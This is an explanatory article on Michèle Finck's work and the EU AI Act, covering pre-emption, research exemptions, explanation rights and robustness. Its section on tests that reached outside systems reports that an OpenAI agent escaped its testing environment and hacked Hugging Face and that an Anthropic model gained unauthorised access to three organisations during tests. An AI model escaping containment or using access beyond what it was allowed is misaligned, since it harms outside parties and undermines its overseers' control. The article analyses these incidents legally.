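# Michèle Finck on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

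## Michèle Finck's work and the laws it concerns

Michèle Finck is Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence at the University of Tübingen and co-directs its CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law. She specializes in European Union law, and for about a decade she has written mostly on how it deals with new digital technology. The two most important laws for this work are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the processing of personal data, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Finck published a commentary on the whole AI Act in 2026. That year the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed her to the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise on the Act's enforcement.

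### From regions and platforms to AI

Finck started out as a constitutional lawyer with an interest in regions and cities. The earliest articles in the University of Tübingen's list of her *Publications* date from 2014 and cover localism in constitutional change and local authorities in climate regulation. Her first book, *Subnational Authorities in EU Law*, came out in 2017. By then she had moved on to the platform economy, at first still with an interest in cities, and had written "Sharing and the City" with Sofia Ranchordás in 2016. In 2018 she analysed the Uber Spain case, in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Uber was an internet platform or a transport company.

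In 2018, Finck also published a book on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers copy and that are hard to alter later, and her first article on how the GDPR applies to them. She then wrote mainly about data protection, including what counts as personal data, who is responsible for it, and, with computer scientists, how to make a recommender system collect less of it. Before Tübingen, she worked at two British universities, the London School of Economics and Oxford, and at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck*. In 2021, the institute published one of her papers on data minimisation, written with Asia Biega, in its research series.

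At Tübingen, AI became her main subject. Her papers there cover explanations of automated decisions, the robustness that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, the Act's exemptions for research, and the powers the Act takes away from member states. The last topic returns to the constitutional questions she began with. She has also advised public bodies for some time. She sat on the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI and, as the University of Tübingen's *News* reported, joined a United Nations working group on data governance.

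### The GDPR: whose data, and who answers for them

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Article 4 defines the terms that the rest of the law relies on. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, who is called the data subject. A full name usually identifies someone directly, while a customer number identifies them only to somebody who can connect it to a name. Much legal argument concerns how easy that connection has to be before the law applies. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data.

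When a bank scores loan applicants, the applicants are data subjects and the bank is the controller. A cloud company that stores the files on the bank's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. The bank needs a legal ground for using the applicants' data and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. It must also respond to applicants who want to see or correct their data or, in some cases, have it erased. These rules assume that the controller can be identified, which is easy with a bank but much harder with a blockchain that nobody runs. Finck's writings on blockchain deal with this problem.

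The AI Act places its duties on different people. If a software company built the bank's scoring tool and sells it under its own name, that company is the provider and has most of the duties, while the bank is a deployer because it uses the system in its own business. The AI Act and the GDPR apply at the same time, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from narrow exceptions, one of which the EU widened in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers and deployers in exceptional cases to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.

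### The AI Act: systems by risk, models by capability

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component of such systems that can perform many different tasks. It becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a chat window. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The final law therefore regulates systems according to the risk of their use, and models according to what they can do.

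The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already covers and that needs a third-party assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A provider can still argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before the system goes on the market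 and register the system in an EU database. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Below that level, the Act mostly requires transparency, so that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content. The Act classes all other AI, which is most of it, as minimal or no risk and sets no specific rules for it.

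The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, whose providers must give information about how they trained the model, including a summary of the training data, and respect copyright. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then also assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Commission can decide to put a model trained with less computation in the same class, based on criteria such as the size of its dataset or its number of users.

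The split also determines who supervises whom. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to systems built on a model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions for particular sectors.

### How standards fill in the requirements

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Engineers cannot test for "appropriate", and the Act leaves most of the work of making the requirement testable to harmonised standards. The Commission asks two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to write the technical specifications. Once the EU lists the resulting standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities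 must assume that its system meets the requirement until somebody shows otherwise. Providers may choose another route, but must then justify it themselves. Committees of technical experts therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

The Commission requested harmonised standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, CEN and CENELEC missed that date and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation. By then the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to a code of practice instead, which helps them comply but creates no presumption of conformity.

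### What applies in December 2026

The missing standards are one reason why the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to postpone them, and the European Parliament backed an amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law bears the date of 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Its recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law, blame late standards and guidance as well as member states that were late in setting up their authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the resulting schedule:

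| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; EU and national governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement, including against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking synthetic content |
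| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026 the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not. Some systems may never have to meet them. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that a single unit sold in time covers all later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool to private banks indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in AI literacy.

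By August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had been under their current duties for a year, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until that month, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not seem eager to start with fines, since the European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them.

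### The commentary

Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by Oxford University Press early in 2026, runs to more than 800 pages. It is an article-by-article commentary, the kind of book practising lawyers constantly use to look up what a provision means. After an introduction, thirteen chapters follow the thirteen chapters of the Act in order. Finck gives 81 numbered paragraphs to Article 2, on the law's scope, and 286 to the definitions in Article 3. The introduction includes 18 paragraphs on the Act in the light of regulatory theory and one on geopolitics.

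A few months later, Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026) arranged their commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by theme, which is the other common approach. Finck's order suits a reader with a question about one clause, but her articles are more useful for arguments that cut across many clauses. Finck's book came out about half a year before the Digital Omnibus, so anyone who uses it on AI literacy, safety components, the AI Office's powers over systems or the dates of application also needs the amended text.

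### The Scientific Panel

The commentary's 32 paragraphs on Article 68 cover the Scientific Panel, which Finck has since joined. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, and Tübingen announced her membership on 2 July. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for a renewable 24-month term. It calls them "leading technical experts", and many, including Yoshua Bengio, are computer scientists. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, also allows for expertise in fundamental rights and other matters relevant to enforcement. Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

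The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, and national authorities can also ask for its help. Its strongest power is the qualified alert. If members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a reasoned alert with the support of a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures, and it can lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if a third of the members agree, but the AI Office may refuse.

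The Commission still makes the decisions, and the panel's influence depends on how seriously the AI Office takes it. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) describes Finck's appointment as a move from studying the rules to "helping put them into practice". She has criticised the drafting of some of those rules in print. She is now one of 60 members and has a duty of confidentiality, so the panel's alerts and opinions do not reveal her own views. The panel's agenda has already gone well beyond interpreting legal texts. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, members discussed the prospect of self-improving AI systems and incidents in which developers lost control of models.

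## What the AI Act covers: national laws displaced and research exempted

The AI Act sets no specific rules for most AI systems, but Finck thinks that it still mostly prevents member states from writing their own, and that this is probably its main effect. She makes this argument in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 Common Market Law Review article about pre-emption, which is the loss of a member state's power to legislate on a matter because EU legislation already covers it.

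### All AI covered, some of it regulated

The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to replace diverging national rules so that the internal market works. Some laws of this kind set a minimum level of protection and let member states go further. Others set a level that states may neither weaken nor tighten, which lawyers call maximum harmonisation. Finck reads the AI Act as a law of the second kind.

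The more the AI Act covers, the more national law it displaces. Its definition of an AI system is based on inference, so it includes spam filters and film recommenders as well as tools for diagnosing cancer. According to Finck, the Act occupies nearly all of the policy space for AI systems but puts substantive obligations on only a fraction of them. The EU has chosen not to legislate for the rest, and member states no longer have the power to do so. She concludes that the Act deregulates far more than it regulates and calls it a "constitutional oddity".

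Finck presents this as an observation, not a criticism of harmonisation. A company that sells software across the EU would rather deal with one AI law than with 27, and she sees preventing such fragmentation as the Act's real purpose. She objects to how people talk about the Act. Her "legal imaginations" are the stories that lawyers and politicians hold about what a law is and does, and she thinks they influence courts as well as public debate. For instance, a judge who thinks of the Act as a safety law might see a stricter national rule as extra protection, while one who thinks of it as a market law might see the same rule as an obstacle to trade.

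Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had already warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that maximum harmonisation could pre-empt legitimate national AI policy. They treated this as one of several problems with the Commission's draft, while Finck sees pre-emption as the main effect of the finished law.

### A national bias test for car insurance

Suppose a member state suspects that car insurers overcharge people in immigrant neighbourhoods, and its parliament wants to require a yearly bias test for every AI system that sets car insurance premiums. Annex III lists the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance, so the Act doesn't class these systems as high-risk and requires no such test. They still count as AI systems under the Act if they learned their prices from data.

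The state's main obstacle is Recital 1, according to which the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A mandatory test restricts marketing and use, and the Act authorises no such test for insurance premiums. On Finck's reading, the parliament would have to drop its plan.

The Act leaves the states some powers, but they don't help here. Article 2(11) allows laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI. A state could try to require a bias test for a shift-planning tool, even one that isn't high-risk, but a driver buying insurance is not a worker in this sense. States may also adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Article 114 TFEU separately lets a state introduce a stricter rule after the EU has harmonised a field, but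 only if the state has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, the problem is specific to that state, and the Commission approves the rule.

If an actuary had written the price table by hand, it would not be an AI system, and the AI Act would not stop the state from requiring the test. It is a little strange that the state loses powers over the new technology that it keeps over the old. A broad definition of AI, which people who want strict regulation tend to favour, therefore takes more power away from national parliaments.

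### Ways around pre-emption

A government could defend its bias test by arguing that Recital 1 is only a recital. The EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to help interpret an article but not to derogate from it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in another context in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The government could add that no article of the Act deals with bias in car insurance, and that the EU has not harmonised what it has not regulated. The reply is that the lawmakers did deal with such systems, because they looked at AI as a whole, picked out the uses that needed requirements, and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for the others in Article 95. Leaving those other uses without requirements looks more like a decision than a gap, so the reply seems stronger, though only the Court can settle the matter.

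A more promising route is to regulate the decision rather than the software. Melanie Fink, a different scholar from Michèle Finck, discusses a related question in Verfassungsblog's *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* (2025). In her example, an authority uses AI risk profiles to look for student loan fraud. The Act regulates the profiling and requires the authority to explain the AI's role in the decision. But whether the decision breaches non-discrimination law probably remains a question for national law, because the Act mainly covers AI systems rather than the decisions people make with them.

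Fink is asking when the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds national authorities, not when states lose the power to legislate. Still, the distinction suggests how the parliament could redraft its law. It could forbid discriminatory premiums however the insurer calculates them, and make the insurer prove that its prices are fair. Insurers would then have to test their AI systems anyway. If this works, pre-emption applies to laws that single out AI but mostly not to laws about outcomes. A court might object if the new law were plainly the old one reworded.

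Other laws still apply despite the Act's deregulatory effect. Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as sitting on top of "a mountain of existing EU law", and the car insurer still has to comply with the GDPR and EU rules against discrimination. Member states lose the power to pass laws specifically about AI. How much they lose in practice depends on which laws they would have passed, which is hard to know.

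Some scholars also give the market less weight than Finck does. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, treat the Act as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail because the two traditions are structured so differently. Finck argues that the Act should be seen as both a regulatory framework and a tool of market integration, so she and these scholars disagree about which purpose explains more of the law.

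### Two exemptions for research

Outside the AI Act's scope, providers have no duties under it, and member states presumably keep their power to regulate. Research is one area where that scope is unclear. In a 2025 editorial for the journal GRUR International, "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption", Finck argues that the research exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers can't be sure whether the Act covers their work, according to the University of Tübingen's summary. The safe space that legislators intended may not exist, and she calls for clearer guidance.

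The two most important provisions depend on when a system is placed on the market or put into service. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose.

| | Article 2(6): scientific purpose | Article 2(8): before release |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | AI systems and models, and their output | Research, testing and development activity |
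| Purpose | Scientific research and development only | Any, including a commercial product |
| Period | Continues once the system is in service | Ends when the system goes on the market or into service |
| Main limit | A second purpose ends the exemption | Does not cover testing in real-world conditions |

The research exemption in Article 2(8) may add very little, because a provider's duties under the Act mostly begin when a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo therefore sees the provision as consistent with the Act's existing scope, not as an exception to it. Companies still have to think about the Act early. A provider of a high-risk system, for example, must document its design choices, and can hardly do that properly once the design is finished.

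The limit on real-world testing is hard to apply. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, imagine a diagnostic system in a hospital room that records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to a laboratory, but never shows doctors its output. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so this may well count, and the developer would then need consent and official approval. If the developer only wants to check that the data transfer works, the device may still be in the development phase, although a patient could see no difference between the two cases.

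### Joint projects and basic research

The word "sole" makes the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrow. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images, and uses it only for laboratory research, is exempt. If the university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it for the same research, the exemption doesn't apply, because the company built it for something else. Meszaros and colleagues also consider a hospital team that starts building a tool to detect skin cancer in patients, but decides halfway to finish it purely for research. They find no clear answer, since "sole purpose" might refer to the purpose throughout the project or only at its end.

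University-industry projects fit badly into this scheme. Some public funders require an industrial partner, even for work with no obvious application, and the partner will usually want to be able to use the results, so it is hard to argue that the project has only one purpose. Meszaros and colleagues also ask whether a model that proves commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively. The text doesn't settle this, though the sensible answer would be that the duties start when the commercial use starts.

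Even basic research, which has no product in view, can be hard to classify by purpose, because a new training method that comes out of pure curiosity can end up in the next commercial model. Wernick and Meding (2025), who work at the Tübingen institute that Finck co-directs, warn in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that basic researchers could also fall under the Act by publishing their work. They point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Machine learning conferences encourage researchers to upload their code and models to public platforms such as GitHub, and the law could treat an upload as placing on the market even if downloads are free. A later version of the paper, for the 2026 ICML conference, is titled *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*.

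This is a fair reading of the text, but the danger seems smaller than the titles suggest. Making something available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university group that shares a model with colleagues has a good defence, though a company's research department has a weaker one. The heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and many published research models are neither.

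The Commission has taken a more relaxed view. Wernick and Meding quote its website's statement that the Act doesn't apply to AI research, testing and development before marketing or use, and they cite the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero for a similar opinion. But this largely repeats Article 2(8) and doesn't cover what happens after an upload or when a company joins the project, so Finck's call for guidance still seems justified.

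Any guidance would have to define scientific research, which the Act does not define. The GDPR offers a broad model, whose Recital 159 includes applied and privately funded research. Pistillo credits Finck's editorial with drawing the parallel between the two laws, but he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product development partly by scale and by whether the work happens under controlled conditions. If privately funded research counts as scientific, AI companies can claim the exemption for much of what their research departments do.

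### Tests that reached outside systems

Bertuzzi reported in *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (April 2025) that lawyers were unsure whether the Act applied during development. By the autumn of 2026 the Commission needed an answer, because that summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

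Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

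Finck's editorial predates these incidents, and the following application of the two provisions is not hers. The Scientific Panel warned the Commission in October that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, but the panel gives such advice collectively.

Article 2(6) probably doesn't exempt a model that either company meant to sell, because science was then not the model's only purpose. A model built purely to study dangerous behaviour might qualify. Pistillo cites such models as an example of scientific research, partly because researchers can keep them under controlled conditions. A test that an agent can escape from would fit that criterion poorly, though Pistillo leaves open how far a chemicals law should guide the reading of the AI Act.

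Article 2(8) suits the companies much better. Euronews described both incidents as happening before the models were on the EU market, which is the period the provision exempts. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The wording is therefore a problem for the official's argument. An escape doesn't supply anyone with a model or use one for an intended purpose, so it is hard to see how it places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously fit either, since the companies never meant to test their agents on other people's computers.

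The Commission would have a better case if a company was already using the model for its own work. Pistillo argues that a provider which uses an AI system internally in the EU has put it into service, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. This argument is harder to make for models, because the Act refers to placing them on the market, not putting them into service. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. The recital makes an exception for models used for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company whose model has broken into other organisations' systems may struggle to meet the last condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model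 is outside the Act because it was never released outside the company.

Scannell seems right about the escapes themselves, and much depends on what the companies were doing with the models at the time. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

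If the Commission loses this argument, a member state could try to set its own containment rules for AI laboratories on its territory, because a test that falls outside the Act is presumably outside its pre-emptive effect too. In response, the laboratories would no doubt cite Recital 1, which also mentions restrictions on the development of AI.

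## Explanations and robustness: what the law asks and what machine learning can deliver

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent, accurate and robust, among other things. Whether machine learning can deliver these qualities is partly a technical question, and Finck has worked on it with computer scientists. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022) argued that a popular way of explaining AI decisions fails in the situations where people most often ask for an explanation. They wrote while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so their legal analysis concerns a draft, but their technical argument doesn't depend on that draft.

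### A refused loan

A bank uses a model to decide on loans and refuses an applicant, who suspects discrimination and asks why. The bank knows the applicant may use the answer against it, so it would rather give an answer that is hard to challenge than one that reveals much. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing. For instance, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to be as useful as possible to doctors. Many papers on explanation methods implicitly assume a cooperative context, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial ones.

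The bank's model may be a black box, too complicated for anyone to see how it reaches a result. The bank can still run a separate algorithm afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation of the single decision. One common form is the feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact about the applicant contributed. The applicant might learn that a low income counted heavily. Two well-known methods are LIME, which measures how the model's output changes for data close to the applicant's, and SHAP, which is based on comparing the applicant with a reference group. The other common form is the counterfactual explanation, for which the algorithm searches for a similar, imaginary applicant whom the model would have accepted and reports the difference. It might show that the real applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 more in earnings.

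Lawmakers hope that explanations will create trust and help people contest a decision or do better next time. Bordt and colleagues point out that explanations can do this only if they are true. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to explain themselves honestly, because lies tend to come out and destroy trust, but a bank that deals with an applicant only once has less reason to be honest.

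It is also unclear what a true explanation would be. There is no single correct way to measure how much each variable contributed to the output of a complicated function with dozens of them, so every method has to make its own assumptions. Sometimes the data don't contain the real reason. If nobody recorded who smokes, a model that predicts a disease from age and blood pressure can't be used to identify smoking as the reason.

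### Four choices for the bank

No explanation is uniquely correct, so the bank can choose among many plausible ones. Bordt and colleagues identified four things the bank can vary and tested them on small public datasets.

The bank can choose the explanation algorithm. The researchers trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 characteristics whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then had four algorithms explain the same prediction about the same person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains. The researchers accept that these methods measure different things and that nobody should expect them to agree, but their point is that the bank decides which of those things to measure.

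The bank can choose the algorithm's parameters. A counterfactual method, for example, needs a definition of how similar two applicants are, and several definitions are reasonable. Even a single method can produce many explanations. On the German Credit dataset, which describes borrowers by 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank could give the applicant whichever one is least likely to lead to a complaint.

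The bank can also influence explanations through the model itself, because they depend on the exact shape of its decision boundary, the border between the cases it accepts and those it refuses. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of their predictions and were about equally accurate, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. When two models perform equally well, an outsider would struggle to argue that the bank had picked the wrong one. In the most worrying test, SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer model with 96% accuracy looked much like those of a model trained on random labels.

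Finally, the bank can choose the reference data, which is the set of people with whom SHAP compares the applicant. In a toy example with two groups, which one can imagine as men and women applying for credit, the researchers explained one decision twice. They compared the person first with members of the same group and then with everyone. Changing the comparison set moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

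These tests show how much leeway a bank has, but not how often banks exploit it. They all use explanations of single decisions based on tabular data (rows of named characteristics), so the results may not apply to a language model that reads application letters. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to simple models that people can interpret directly, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

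### Testing the model directly

A regulator could appoint an examiner to check the bank's explanations. To tell whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to submit made-up applicants and see what the model decides. With that access, she no longer needs the explanations, because she can change an applicant's sex or postcode and see whether the decision changes, or compare refusal rates between groups using data she chooses. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

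Access to the source code and training data doesn't make the explanations much more useful. It lets an examiner rule out crude manipulation, but she still has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. The authors leave open which legal requirements an examiner can check by querying a model, and warn that a thorough examination takes a lot of staff and money. Testing seems better suited to finding discrimination across many applicants than to helping one applicant understand her own case. If lawmakers won't leave the bank any discretion, the authors see no solution except to forbid black boxes for such decisions, which might hold back innovation.

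### What the law became

In 2022 the authors found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR or the draft Act, and asked legislators to clarify what they wanted. The final Act is somewhat clearer. Article 13 keeps most of the draft's wording and requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, which helps the bank more than the applicant. Article 86, which was not in the Commission's draft, gives the applicant rights. According to *Déjà vu?*, a paper that compares it with the GDPR, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

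A bank can describe the system's role without an explanation algorithm, for example by saying that its staff always follow the score or that they treat it as one factor among several. But if the score determined the decision, the bank can hardly describe the main elements of that decision without explaining how a black-box system produced the score.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article broadly, ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's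 *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. Only Recital 71 does, and lawyers argued for years about whether that was enough to create a right to one.

They got an answer in February 2025, when the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, so the court in Vienna suspected the information was false.

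The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't just send her a formula or list every step of the calculation, and the model's complexity doesn't excuse it from explaining. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

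The judgment settles whether the right exists but only partly answers Bordt and colleagues. CK's case supports their view that companies can't be trusted to explain their own decisions, although the apparent contradiction was much cruder than anything in their tests. The judges insisted that the explanation cover what the agency "actually applied", which should rule out such contradictions. But they also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the agency could have a hundred of them to choose from. It could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have helped without mentioning that a different address would have helped too. One remedy, which the judgment doesn't require, would be to let CK ask about the changes that interest her, giving her a small version of the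 examiner's access.

*The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) approaches the right to an explanation through Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. Loredan found no earlier study that took this approach. It would fit the 2022 paper well, because a company's choice of model and data determines the range of possible explanations long before anyone asks for one.

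The AI Act comes closer to providing an examiner like the one in the paper. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities access to the data that providers used to train and test high-risk systems. If tests based on those data and the documentation aren't enough, the authorities can also ask for the source code. But the rules for high-risk credit scoring only start to apply in December 2027, and the authorities will need enough experts to use these powers.

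### Reasons from public authorities

Public bodies had to justify their decisions long before they used AI. Under the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions without being asked, and the reasons must be clear enough for a court to judge whether the decision was lawful. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) examines whether this duty still works when EU bodies rely on AI. Fink and Finck conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several things unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps.

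The duty covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also applies when a human official makes the final decision. But if an official refuses a traveller entry because a system rated her as a risk, the official may know only the rating. A post-hoc algorithm could then supply plausible reasons that had no part in the decision. Like the bank, the authority would also have an interest in defending its decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, which came after Fink and Finck's article, should help where Annex III lists the use, as it does for parts of border control, but it doesn't give the official any more information.

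### Accidents and attacks

People affected by an AI system also need it to keep working when conditions change or somebody interferes with it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) analyse Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They read robustness as protection against unintentional problems, such as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different from the ones the model was trained on. Cybersecurity in the Act concerns deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data. Machine learning researchers would call the first non-adversarial robustness and the second adversarial robustness.

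The split doesn't fit the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidents as well as attacks among cyber threats. The AI Act presumes that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. So a provider whose certificate covers accidental failures may not know whether that counts towards cybersecurity, robustness or both. Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's 2021 draft. A year earlier, the Commission's White Paper on AI had treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness.

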